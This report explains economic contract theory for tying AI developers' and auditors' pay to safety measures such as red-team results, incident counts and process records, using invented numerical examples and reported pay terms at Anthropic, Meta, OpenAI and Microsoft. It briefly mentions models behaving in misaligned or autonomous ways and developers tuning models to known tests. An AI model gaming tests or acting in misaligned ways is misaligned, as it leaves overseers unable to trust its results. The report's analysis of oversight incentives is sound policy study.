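# Which safety measures should count in the pay of AI developers and auditors

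## Who pays the developers and auditors of AI systems, and for what?

Companies have long used incentive pay, which depends on results, to reward sales, profit and a rising share price. A newer question is whether some of the pay for companies that build advanced AI systems, and for the outsiders who check those systems, should depend on how safe the systems are, and if so, on what evidence. Economists have a good deal of relevant theory about contracts in which one side does the work and the other sees only part of it.

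A team of five engineers with a free month before a model's release could spend it making the model better at writing code, or finding and closing off ways to talk the model into helping someone break into a hospital's network. The coding work would raise test scores within days and sales within a quarter. The safety work would usually have no visible result except the absence of incidents, which in most years the employer would also see from a team that skipped it.

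A year without a serious incident is weak evidence that a team did its safety work, even if that work halves the risk. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the chance of a serious incident in the year after release is 10% if the team skips the work and 5% if the team does it. An employer who initially thought it 50% likely that the team had done the work should raise that estimate to only about 51% after a year without an incident (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.90). An incident would be stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to about 33%, but incidents are rare. A bonus for incident-free years would therefore mostly reward luck. A bonus for sales would reward coding, and even well-meaning developers could respond by spending their time on that instead of safety work.

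### The parties and the measures

The payer is whoever sets the pay or the contract terms, and the paid party is whoever works under them. Economists call them the principal and the agent, but in AI an "agent" is usually a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools. Safety effort is the work and restraint that make a system safer, and the payer cannot fully observe it. The definition includes restraint because some of the most valuable effort consists of holding back, such as delaying a release or leaving a tool switched off.

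The payer does observe measures, meaning anything on which pay or a contract term can depend. Four kinds matter most for AI safety. An evaluation score is a model's result on a fixed set of tests, such as the share of dangerous requests that it refuses. A red-team result is what people or programs find when they try to make a system fail. An incident count is the number of harmful or unauthorised events reported in a period, so it depends on someone reporting them. A process record is evidence that safety work took place, such as the time a team took to fix a flaw after someone pointed it out. Evaluation scores and red-team results can be ready before a release. Incidents come after it, sometimes long after, and process records accumulate throughout.

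### Three kinds of contract

The most obvious contract is pay inside a company. A board sets the terms for the chief executive, and lower managers set them for engineers and researchers. Unlike any outsider, the company can examine the work directly by reading the code, sitting in the meetings and asking colleagues. It also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from capability work too.

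A developer's customers and insurers can tie the terms of their contracts to safety. A hospital group that licenses a model could ask for a refund or the right to end the contract after a breach, and an insurer could base its premium on test results. Neither can watch the engineers, so both have to rely on measures that the developer provides or a third party collects.

Investors also write terms of this kind. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to revenue targets. Rewarding revenue can work against safety, even apart from the risk of rushed releases. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service,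 a group that probably includes rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so at that rate these customers paid it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Cutting them off is a form of restraint, but it also lowers the revenue counted toward Google's targets unless the funding contract excludes their payments.

Auditors, meaning anyone hired to check a system or a developer's claims about it, need to be considered separately from developers. More safety effort by a developer should make good results more frequent, while more effort by an auditor should make the report more accurate, and an accurate report may well be bad news. If a payer rewards both for good results, the developer may produce a safer system, but the auditor will produce a more favorable report. The payer is also often the company being audited,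 which has its own reasons to want a favorable report.

### What Anthropic pays for

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, discloses the pay of three executives: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. The figures below come from Financial Express's account of the filing. Restricted stock units are promises of shares that become the holder's own, or "vest", once certain conditions are met. Options are rights to buy shares at a fixed price.

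| | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, 2025 | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Stock units granted in 2025, value | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | none |
| Options granted in 2025, value | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | none |
| Security, share buyback and other | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total, 2025 | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |
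| Stock units granted in 2026, number | 2,911,440 | 2,911,440 | 1,862,140 |
| Options granted in 2026, number | 1,431,490 | 1,431,490 | 1,122,840 |

Rao's 2025 total looks small because his main award, options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each, dates from his hiring in 2024.

According to Financial Express, the stock units pay out only if the executive stays at the company while they vest in instalments and the registration of Anthropic's shares takes effect. The second condition was met on November 18, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the Commission had declared the registration effective that day. Anthropic priced the shares at $83.

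After that, the value of the award follows the share price. Economists define the weight on a measure as the amount by which pay changes when the measure moves by one unit. Each of the Amodeis received a total of 4,628,440 stock units in 2025 and 2026, so the weight on the share price is about $4.6 million per dollar for each of them once all the units have vested, before tax and excluding options and shares they already own. An early assumption put the listing price at $74. The final price differed by nine dollars, a difference worth about $42 million to each of them, more than sixty times the salary either drew in 2025.

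The founders have also started to sell shares. Mint reports that each of the seven planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, which would have brought in $250 million apiece at $74 a share. Together that makes 23,648,646 shares, exactly the number that Anthropic's announcement attributes to selling stockholders, so at $83 a share each founder's sale comes to about $280 million before costs. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually, which may weaken their personal incentive to raise the share price, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

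The terms for ordinary staff are similar. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes stock units with a service condition, which takes four years to satisfy for most awards, and a "performance condition". The performance condition was again the registration, a single event that applied equally to holders who spent the year testing models for dangerous behaviour and those who spent it selling subscriptions. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of stock-unit expense. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* adds that outstanding options were then worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices, and that the company had 5,300 employees by the end of September.

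Limits on selling keep these people exposed to the share price for a while. Certain holders could transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its financial results for 2026.

Anthropic has a clawback, a term that lets a company take back pay already awarded if a failure comes to light later. Financial Express describes it as a policy for recovering compensation after a financial restatement, in which the company corrects its published accounts. Releasing a dangerous model based on a careless test would not make the accounts wrong, so executives would keep their pay.

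None of the pay terms that these outlets report depends on a safety measure. Such a term may still exist, since the prospectus runs to nearly 440 pages and the board can weigh safety in private when it decides on next year's grant. But its absence from the reports is strange, because the first of the 88 risks that Anthropic lists for investors is that its models have behaved, and may again behave, "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Reporters would probably have reported a pay condition on that subject.

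Anthropic addresses the problem mostly through who gets to make decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a structure in which the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. This structure protects decision-makers from impatient shareholders but does little about what they personally gain when the share price rises.

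Anthropic's trustees are paid on quite different terms, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives $25,000 more. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or on actions that the company takes, and they may not buy or hold its shares. The trustees are overseers, not auditors, but these rules are plainly meant to keep a stake in the company from affecting their judgement. A drawback of fixed pay is that trustees earn the same however carefully they oversee the company.

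Safety could enter executive pay through two existing board committees that share a member. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. He also sits on the safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Meta, OpenAI and the share price

Meta went further than Anthropic by making the share price an explicit target. In March 2026, Mint reports, it offered stock options to top executives for the first time since it went public in 2012. The offer excluded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The first batch unlocks if the shares reach $1,116.08, 88% above their price when the offer was made. The highest target is $3,727.12, more than six times the price at the time of the offer.

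Meta will release all the options by August 2030 whatever happens to its share price, so the share-price targets affect only when executives get them. A company spokesperson correctly stressed that an option has value only if the share price "meaningfully exceeds the exercise price". Both the timing and the value of the options therefore depend on the share price.

OpenAI pays its staff heavily in stock, although its shares do not yet trade on an exchange. *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, by Jacobs, cites figures the company gave to investors, which show stock pay averaging about $1.5 million per person across roughly 4,000 employees. The *Wall Street Journal* found that this was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. OpenAI also dropped a rule that new staff had to work for six months before any shares vested.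 The rule was a crude test of whether a person had stayed and done the job, and OpenAI dropped it because competitors, especially Meta, were offering researchers enormous sums to leave.

In 2025, the average staff of 110 at OpenAI's British subsidiary received about $1.06 million each in salary and about $2 million each in shares, according to the subsidiary's accounts as reported in Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* notes that the share figure is an accounting cost, not cash that staff received. Staff can in practice sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors, and the shares' value moves with OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026.

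Executive pay also depends on share value at companies outside the AI laboratories. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent, made $10.9 million in 2025 by the usual count. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* also gives a figure of $213.9 million, which includes the change in value of shares he has yet to receive in full. According to the same article, SpaceX has promised Elon Musk shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. So boards are willing to set conditions unrelated to profit, at least when they can count the result.

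The share price may already serve as a rough safety measure, because an AI company that causes a catastrophe will presumably see its shares collapse, which gives staff who own them a reason to prevent one. This incentive seems most relevant to scandals big enough to hurt the company but small enough for it to survive. But a share cannot fall below zero, while the harm to everyone else can keep growing after the shares are worthless. According to KSL, Anthropic itself has warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people, and shareholders' financial losses would not be proportionate to that harm. The price also moves for many reasons unrelated to safety. An engineer who is one of 5,300 and spends a month working carefully on a dangerous flaw will not see that work reflected in the share price.

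### What companies reward when they put AI into bonus plans

Most large US companies disclose how they pay executives in a proxy statement, a document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Pat Haggerty of Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises boards on pay, reviewed about 2,500 of the statements that public companies filed in 2026 and found that AI was part of executive incentives in some form in 58 of them, or about 2% (*AI in Incentive Plans*).

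Only about seven of the 58 companies (12%) use an explicit AI measure. Another 60% include AI in broader goals for technology or transformation, and 28% leave it to a judgement about the individual executive. Most of these plans reward adoption, such as deploying the tools, training staff or advancing a transformation programme. Very few directly reward revenue or profit from AI.

Safety is a minor part of Haggerty's examples. One company includes work on guidelines for AI use and on managing the risks among an executive's individual goals. A financial services firm links AI governance milestones to its multi-year plan, alongside adoption and deployment. These are process records, and both companies mix them with goals that encourage using more AI sooner. The businesses in the examples are mainly users of AI (a retailer, an insurer, a life sciences company), so the risks they have in mind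 are probably closer to leaked data and embarrassing mistakes than to a model that breaks into other people's computers.

*AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish and Gordon of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, lists some of the companies and their percentages. Qorvo, a chipmaker, put 20% of a long-term award on exploring and deploying AI tools. Juniper Networks put 10% of its annual bonus plan on winning business in AI networking. Recursion, a drug developer, put about 16.7% on a goal to "lead the data and AI revolution" in its field. Ralph Lauren intended to replace the citizenship and sustainability measures in its plan with AI measures for the 2026 fiscal year. Haggerty found an industrial company that had similarly replaced an environmental and social component with an AI adoption measure worth roughly 5%. In at least these two cases, the AI measure replaced one meant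 to represent people other than shareholders.

Haggerty acknowledges that adoption is a weak measure, because a company that pays for deployment may get tools that hardly anyone uses. If a payer can be misled about something as visible as software use, measures of safety effort deserve at least as much suspicion.

### Some partial exceptions

Microsoft has tied some executive pay to the security of its products and systems, which overlaps with AI safety but does not cover all of it. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee that one third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work, starting with the fiscal year that began that July. The company had a strong reason to make the change, because a US government review board had just blamed its security failings for a break-in to official email accounts the year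 before. The design is instructive because the board's compensation committee judges each leader's work as a whole instead of using a formula based on the number of breaches.

OpenAI offers a looser example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because safety work had to get further first, according to Dagens PS. Staff who hold shares would like to be able to sell them on a stock exchange, so if Altman meant it, a large payout for them now depends on progress in safety. That would resemble a gate, a condition that must be met before a release or any bonus, however good the other results are. But a real gate needs a stated test, and Altman can decide at any time that the work has got far enough.

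The European Union has come nearest to setting a general expectation about pay for safety work. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One of its examples is giving the staff who assess and reduce the gravest risks incentives and enough independence to avoid excessive risk-taking and judge the dangers without bias. This covers the right people, and the request for unbiased assessment addresses the fact that a company can also use pay to influence what its own staff find. The Code specifies no percentage of pay and no measure, so a company that wants to follow it still has to decide which evidence of safety effort is good enough to base pay on.

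## When does a safety measure belong in a contract?

A company that pays for safety can choose from many measures, most of which have some connection with how carefully its staff worked. Economists have a test for choosing among them, called the informativeness principle. Adding a measure improves a contract if, and only if, it provides information about what the paid party did that the other measures do not. The principle comes from Bengt Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) and Steven Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979). "Moral hazard" is economists' term for the temptation to do less, or to take more risks, when nobody can see.

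To apply the test, the payer works out how probable all its observations would be if the team was careful and if it was careless. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio above 1 is evidence of care, and below 1, of carelessness. A new measure qualifies if the ratio still depends on it once the payer knows the results of all the other measures.

### One measure, then two

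All the numbers in this example are invented. A team values the effort that careful safety work takes, plus whatever else it could have done with the time, at 30. A red-team exercise finds nothing serious (a "pass") with probability 0.8 if the team was careful and 0.5 if it was not. The team cares only about its average pay, and the payer cannot fine it, so pay never falls below zero.

Careful work costs the team 30 and raises its chance of passing from 50% to 80%. The bonus for passing must therefore be at least 100 for the extra chance of winning it to cover the cost. With a bonus of 100, the payer expects to pay a careful team 80, which is 50 more than the work costs. The payer has to give up this surplus because a careless team would still collect 50 on average, and careful work must leave the team at least as well off.

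The second measure in this example is the absence of any incident in the months after release. The probability of no incident is 0.9 after careful work and 0.6 after careless work. For a given level of effort, whether an incident occurs is independent of the red-team result. The table shows the four possible combinations of results.

| Result | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Likelihood ratio |
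|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no incident | 0.72 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| Pass, incident | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Fail, no incident | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Fail, incident | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

If the payer pays only when both results are good, careful work raises the chance of the bonus by 0.42 (from 0.30 to 0.72). A bonus of 71.4 is then enough to get the same work from the team, and expected pay falls from 80 to 51.4 because less of it rewards luck.

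The saving comes entirely from the likelihood ratio. When a bonus depends on an event with likelihood ratio L, the expected pay needed to cover a cost c is c / (1 − 1/L). A red-team pass alone has a ratio of 1.6, so the expected pay is 80. A pass without an incident has a ratio of 2.4, which lowers the expected pay to 51.4. For the same reason, the payer should put the whole bonus on the first row of the table.

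Paying a separate bonus for the same measure would waste it. Corporate bonus plans often add up separate parts, each with its own percentage, and a board might copy that format by offering 50 for a red-team pass and another 50 for the absence of incidents. Careful work would still pay for itself, since it raises the chance of each bonus by 0.3. But the payer would expect to spend 85, more than with the red-team result alone, and no other split between two separate bonuses would cost less than putting everything on the red-team result. Holmström warned in 1979 that if a payer will only consider contracts of a simple form, an informative measure may not improve any of them.

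### Copies, and measures that only look irrelevant

Suppose the payer buys a re-run of the red-team verdict instead of looking at incidents. The re-run agrees with the original verdict 90% of the time, however careful the team was. If the payer requires both verdicts to be good, a careful team qualifies with probability 0.72 and a careless one with probability 0.45. The likelihood ratio is still 1.6. The bonus has to rise to 111.1 because the team wins it less often, and a careful team's expected pay stays at 80.

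The re-run adds nothing because it depends only on a verdict that the payer already has. A safety grade that a consultant calculates from existing test results would also add nothing, as would a second review based only on the first reviewer's report. A red-team exercise with new people can add information because it tests the model again and may find a flaw that the first exercise missed.

*The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) gives the usual summary of the principle, that a contract should include all measures that are informative about effort. A measure does not belong in a contract merely because it is correlated with safety. The re-run, for example, comes out good 74% of the time after careful work and 50% of the time after careless work, so it is clearly correlated with effort, but the payer learns nothing more about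 effort from it once they know the original verdict.

A model's safety also does not always reflect the present team's effort. The model may cause few incidents because hardly anyone uses it, or because the previous team left it in good shape. A measure of usage or of the model's inherited condition would correlate with safety, but it would not by itself be evidence of what the present team did.

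Conversely, a measure with no correlation at all with effort can be very valuable. Suppose the payer tosses a coin to decide whether a strong or a weak red team tests the model, and the developers find out only afterwards. Against the strong team, careful work passes with probability 0.7 and careless work with probability 0.2. Against the weak team the figures are 0.9 and 0.8. On average these are the 0.8 and 0.5 of the original example. The coin toss reveals nothing about effort, but a payer who knows the result can pay 120 for a pass against the strong team and nothing otherwise. Expected pay falls to 42, a bigger saving than the incident measure produced. (The payer could save as much by always hiring the strong team.)

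Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), distinguishes two ways a measure can be informative. It can reflect the paid party's effort directly, or it can reflect outside conditions that helped or hindered that party. Holmström uses the distinction to correct a common accounting rule that people's pay should depend only on what they control. AI developers' pay should take into account who attacks their model, even though the developers do not control that.

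His 1979 paper describes a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the payer can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more when it was a part outside his control. The AI equivalent is an investigation into the cause of an incident. For example, a customer who leaves a password on a public website may cause a breach that no work on the model would have prevented, but a plain incident count would include it like any other.

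The size of an incident may be irrelevant to pay even when its occurrence matters. In Holmström's example of insurance against break-ins, locks affect whether a burglar gets in but not what the burglar takes. The insurer should charge the customer a fixed amount for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss gives no information about the locks. Similarly, the severity of an AI incident gives no information about safety work that only reduces the chance of a failure, so a payer should weight incidents by severity only when the work limits the damage, for example by restricting what a model can reach on a network.

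### Why noise is no disqualification

Holmström shows that even a very noisy measure can do more good than harm, at least if it costs nothing to collect. Noise makes pay depend partly on luck, and most people dislike risky pay, but his argument concerns contracts in which only a small amount of pay depends on the measure.

Suppose a contract's pay depends only on the red-team verdict. The payer then changes it so that, among teams that pass, those without an incident get slightly more and those with one get slightly less, while a careful team's average pay stays the same. Careful teams are more likely to get the higher amount, so their incentive improves in proportion to the stake. The burden of the added risk grows with the square of the stake, so it is very small when the stake is small. If the incentive is worth 2t to the payer at a stake of t and the risk costs 10t² (invented numbers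 again), a stake of 0.5 would be a bad idea because it gains 1 and costs 2.5, but a stake of 0.1 gains 0.2 and costs only 0.1. Noise is therefore a reason to give a measure less weight, but some positive weight is always worthwhile.

The same adjustment fails for a copy. A careful and a careless team that have both passed the original test face identical odds in the re-run, so tying pay to the re-run adds risk without adding any incentive. The payer would do better to offer a fixed sum instead, which a team that dislikes risk would accept even if it were slightly lower than the average payout from the re-run. These two arguments are the core of the proof. Shavell independently proved one half of the result, that informative measures have value.

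Holmström's lecture gives a formula for the best contract when the team dislikes risk and chooses between careful and careless work:

1/u′(s) = λ + μ(1 − 1/L)

Here s is the pay for a particular combination of results, u′(s) is the satisfaction the team would get from one more dollar at that level of pay, and L is the likelihood ratio of the combination. The positive constant λ reflects the need to make the team accept the contract, and the positive constant μ reflects the need to make it prefer careful work. Since neither constant varies with the results, pay can differ between two combinations only if L differs.

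In the model, the payer can predict that the team will work carefully, because the contract is designed to make careful work worthwhile. The payer therefore doesn't need the likelihood ratio to find out whether the team was careful, though using it resembles that kind of statistical inference. The ratio shows which results to reward so that careful work does the most to increase the team's expected pay.

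A noisy measure can improve a contract even if it would be a terrible basis for one on its own. The two-measure example used incident rates that favored the incident measure. With the rates from the opening of this report, 5% after careful work and 10% after careless work, a bonus based on incident-free years alone would have to be 600, and the payer would expect to pay 570 for work that costs 30. But adding the incident-free requirement to a bonus based on the red-team result reduces that bonus from 100 to 96.8 and expected pay from 80 to 73.5.

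### When pay cannot fall below zero

The savings in these examples depend on the rule that the payer cannot fine the team. Suppose the team would agree to receive 50 for a pass and pay 50 for a failure. A careful team would expect 30, just enough to cover its costs, and a careless one would expect zero. The payer could not get careful work for less, so adding a second measure would save nothing. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that, in general, monitoring brings no gain when the paid party is indifferent to risk. Engineers are not indifferent to risk and would not sign a contract with large fines, so this case mainly helps explain where the savings come from.

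But the floor on pay can also make an informative measure useless for setting pay. Suppose that after every failed red-team exercise, an investigator reads the team's records and decides whether to clear it. The investigator clears 90% of careful teams and 50% of careless ones, so the decision is good evidence of care. However, careful teams are still less likely than careless ones to fail and then be cleared (0.18 against 0.25, a ratio of 0.72), while they are 1.6 times as likely to pass. The payer should therefore still put all the money on passing. Teams that fail and are cleared get nothing, and the payer can't give uncleared teams less than that, so the investigation doesn't change anyone's pay.

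*The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) works out when an additional performance measure is worth including in a contract. If pay has a minimum and a maximum and the paid party is indifferent to risk, the best contract pays the maximum above some threshold of performance and the minimum below it (a "live-or-die" contract). An additional measure is then valuable only if it is informative at the threshold, where the payer can still move pay in either direction. If the paid party dislikes risk, additional measures are useful over a wider range, but a measure that is informative only where pay is already at a limit still has no value.

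One example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Investors noticed its misleading accounts only when it was already going bankrupt, and by then clear evidence of wrongdoing could hardly make the managers' position worse. Pay contracts for AI companies will probably have the same problem. If a model causes a disaster, the board is likely to dismiss the executives responsible and their shares may be nearly worthless, so a careful finding about who neglected what will have little effect on their pay. Engineers still need that finding to prevent the next disaster. For setting pay, though, extra measures are most useful in middling cases, such as a model that only just passed its tests.

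This helps explain why real contracts use so few measures. Chaigneau and colleagues argue that critics should take limits on pay into account before calling real contracts inefficient, though they do not claim that these contracts are efficient.

The principle also leaves open how a payer should use a measure that qualifies. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, find that good news need not make a bonus easier to earn. News that conditions were bad, such as weak performance across an industry, should lower the threshold for pay, because a given result is then more impressive. A developer that passes its tests in a year when new attack methods defeat most of its rivals should likewise face a lower threshold.

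### More than one way to neglect safety

So far the team has had only two options, careful and careless. Real teams can neglect safety in several ways, and a measure that is informative about one may be useless for another. Chaigneau and colleagues (2019) give the example of an employee who could shirk or could spend the firm's money on a speculative project that suits his research interests. A record of his hours in the office is evidence of whether he shirked. If the temptation is the pet project, the record has no value, since he will be in the office either way. A targeted audit of what he worked on would be informative about both.

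An AI developer's staff are more likely to be overworked than idle, but they are tempted to spend those long days making the model more capable rather than safer. A log of hours worked would not show this. A log of hours spent on safety would be better, but only if someone checked what work was done in them.

A measure that is informative about every kind of neglect almost always has some value, but it can be worthless by coincidence. In *The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (2014), Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb construct a case with two tempting alternatives to the work that the payer wants. After a good result, one reading of the measure is half as likely under the first alternative as under the desired work, and the other reading is half as likely under the second. Paying more for either reading discourages one alternative and encourages the other by the same amount, so the best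 contract ignores the measure. Any slight change in the probabilities would give the measure some value.

*Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, a paper in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, considers someone whom the payer must reward both for producing a new project and for reporting truthfully when it is ready. In that setting, whether a measure belongs in the contract depends both on how informative it is and on how severe the conflict is between the payer and the person being paid. Similarly, a safety team has to look for flaws and then report them, possibly to a manager who would prefer not to know.

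### What a measure costs

The strongest argument for including every measure is that a free one cannot make the best contract worse, because the payer can always ignore it. But safety measures are rarely free, and this argument shows only that a measure has some value, not how much. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) points out that the benefit is hard to compare with the cost of monitoring, because economists usually cannot solve for the best contract and see how it changes as a measure becomes more precise.

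In the two-measure example, adding the incident measure saves 28.6 in pay, so the payer should spend no more than that on collecting it. With the more realistic incident rates, the limit is about 6.5. A thorough search for incidents, which might involve reading customers' logs and interviewing their security staff, could easily cost more than it saves.

Holmström suggests two ways to spend less on measurement. One is to collect the second measure only after certain results on the first. In the example, incidents affect pay only if the team passed the red-team exercise, so the payer needn't search for them in the 20% of cases where a careful team fails. The payer could then afford up to 35.7 per search instead of 28.6. The other way is to check at random. If the payer searches for incidents in half the cases where a team passes, and pays 142.9 only to teams whose search finds none, expected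 pay remains 51.4 at half the cost of searching. The disadvantage is that pay depends more on chance, because a careful team could pass the exercise, cause no incidents and still get nothing if the payer didn't search.

Payers can also simplify the measures they use. Holmström notes that sorting a detailed measure into two categories is often enough to improve a contract, although this loses information. A board may get much of the benefit of a long red-team report from the answer to one question, such as whether the testers found any way to make the model give usable help with a cyberattack.

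### When developers can shape the measures

In Holmström's original model, the paid party decides only how hard to work, and the rest is left to chance. Developers can also choose which flaws to fix, which tests to prepare for and which events to record as incidents. Recent theory covers the opposite extreme, where the paid party can adjust the probability of every combination of results, including results that cannot be written into a contract.

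Someone who can produce any pattern of results will produce whichever pattern pays best. The best contract therefore sets pay as if the payer were trying to infer the outcome it values, rather than the paid party's action. A measure belongs in the contract if it improves that inference, and if the valued outcome can itself go into the contract, no other measure adds anything. In the original model, a full set of completed safety checklists is valuable because careful teams complete more of them. But if a developer can complete checklists without making its AI any safer, paying for them won't necessarily improve safety.

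For ordinary companies, this theory predicts contracts based on a few results that shareholders care about, and executive pay roughly matches that. AI safety fits the theory less well because the outcome that matters most is the absence of serious harm. A contract can refer to harms that people notice and report, but many appear only after the bonus date, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to enforce the contract. So payers will still need substitute measures, and on this theory they should choose those that best predict harm, even if others are better evidence of hard work.

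Developers' control falls between the two extremes and varies by measure. A developer can tune a model to a test it has seen, but has much less control over what millions of strangers will try after the release. Holmström's version of the principle is therefore a better guide to measures that outsiders produce, such as the results of a surprise red-team exercise. For measures the developer can shape, a payer should also ask whether the result could improve while the danger stayed the same.

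## What does a second, correlated measure add?

A second measure can satisfy the informativeness principle and still add very little value. Its value depends largely on whether it is correlated with the first measure, and "correlated" can mean two different things.

Two safety measures may be correlated because both respond to safety effort, so careful developers tend to do well on both. They may also share noise, meaning variation that the paid party does not cause. For example, if two red teams use the same published list of attacks, and those attacks happen to work well against a model one year, both teams will find the model weak, however careful its developers were.

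Two measures can be correlated across developers because both reflect effort or because their noise is correlated, and the correlation between the measures doesn't show how much comes from each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each measure equals effort plus noise with a variance of 1. In one industry, effort also varies between developers with a variance of 1, and the two noises are unrelated. In another, every developer makes the same effort, and the noises have a correlation of 0.5. The measures would have a correlation of 0.5 in both industries, but the second measure would be much more useful in the first. To distinguish the cases, the payer needs results from a period when effort did not change, such as repeated measurements of one team that kept its methods the same.

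### The linear model

The earlier examples used results with two values, such as pass or fail. Many safety measures are numbers, like the share of attacks that a model resists. Economists usually study these with a linear contract, in which each extra point on a measure adds the same amount to pay. Holmström gives a practical reason for this form. A salesperson with a monthly target may delay orders once she has met it, or once she has no hope of meeting it, to get a head start on the next month. With a fixed commission on each sale, she earns the same for one more sale however many she has already made.

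Suppose that a team chooses a level of safety effort, e. Measure i is then

xᵢ = mᵢe + εᵢ

where mᵢ is the measure's sensitivity to effort and εᵢ is noise that averages zero. A matrix S contains the variance of each noise and the covariance of each pair, which is positive if the two tend to move in the same direction. The team receives a fixed sum plus wᵢ for each point on measure i. Effort is worth b per unit to the payer and costs the team e²/2. The team also dislikes risk, so a variance of V in its pay is as bad for it as losing rV/2, where r is its risk aversion.

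The lists of sensitivities and weights are m and w, and m'w is the sum of the products mᵢwᵢ. At effort e, one more unit of effort raises the team's average pay by m'w and costs the team e, so the team chooses e = m'w.

Many combinations of weights produce the same effort, and the payer wants the one that makes pay least risky. A small increase in wᵢ raises effort in proportion to mᵢ and raises the variance of pay in proportion to the i-th entry of Sw. At the best weights, the ratio between these two effects must be the same for every measure, or the payer could reduce risk by shifting weight from one measure to another. Sw is therefore proportional to m, which gives

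w = (e/I) S⁻¹m, where I = m'S⁻¹m

The variance of pay is then e²/I. Since the fixed sum has to compensate the team for its effort and its risk, the payer ultimately bears both costs and chooses e to maximise be − e²/2 − re²/(2I). The solution is

e = b / (1 + r/I)

The quantity I summarises how much information all the measures together contain about effort. When I is very large, effort approaches b, the level the payer would choose if it could see effort directly.

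Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar showed how to set the weights in *Sensitivity, Precision, and Linear Aggregation of Signals for Performance Evaluation* (1989). If the measures' noises are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the measure's sensitivity times its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. If the noises are correlated, each sensitivity must be adjusted for the other measure. For two measures with sensitivities m₁ and m₂, noise variances of 1 and a noise correlation of ρ, the weights are in the ratio (m₁ − ρm₂) to (m₂ − ρm₁).

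### How the value changes with shared noise

The table uses invented values throughout: b = 1, r = 2, a variance of 1 for each noise term, and a sensitivity of 1 for the first measure.

| Sensitivity of second measure | Noise correlation | I | Weights | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second measure | – | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40 |
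| 1 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.345 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.33 and 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.51 and −0.26 | 0.385 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.58 and −0.47 | 0.58 |

Adding a second, equally sensitive measure raises effort by half if its noise is unrelated to the first measure's noise, but hardly at all if the correlation between them is 0.9. The best contract in this model produces a net benefit of be/2, so adding the unrelated measure is worth 0.083 and adding the correlated one is worth 0.006. A payer that could afford to collect the unrelated measure might sensibly refuse to collect the correlated one, even though both respond equally to effort.

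The second measure in the fifth row responds to effort fairly strongly but gets no weight. Its noise is the sum of ρε₁, a multiple of the first measure's noise, and an unrelated remainder. Subtracting ρx₁ from x₂ leaves (m₂ − ρm₁)e plus that remainder. If m₂ = ρm₁, only the remainder is left, so the second measure is a scaled copy of the first with extra noise, like the re-run of the red-team verdict in the previous section. When the noise variances differ, the same condition applies after dividing each sensitivity by the standard deviation of its noise.

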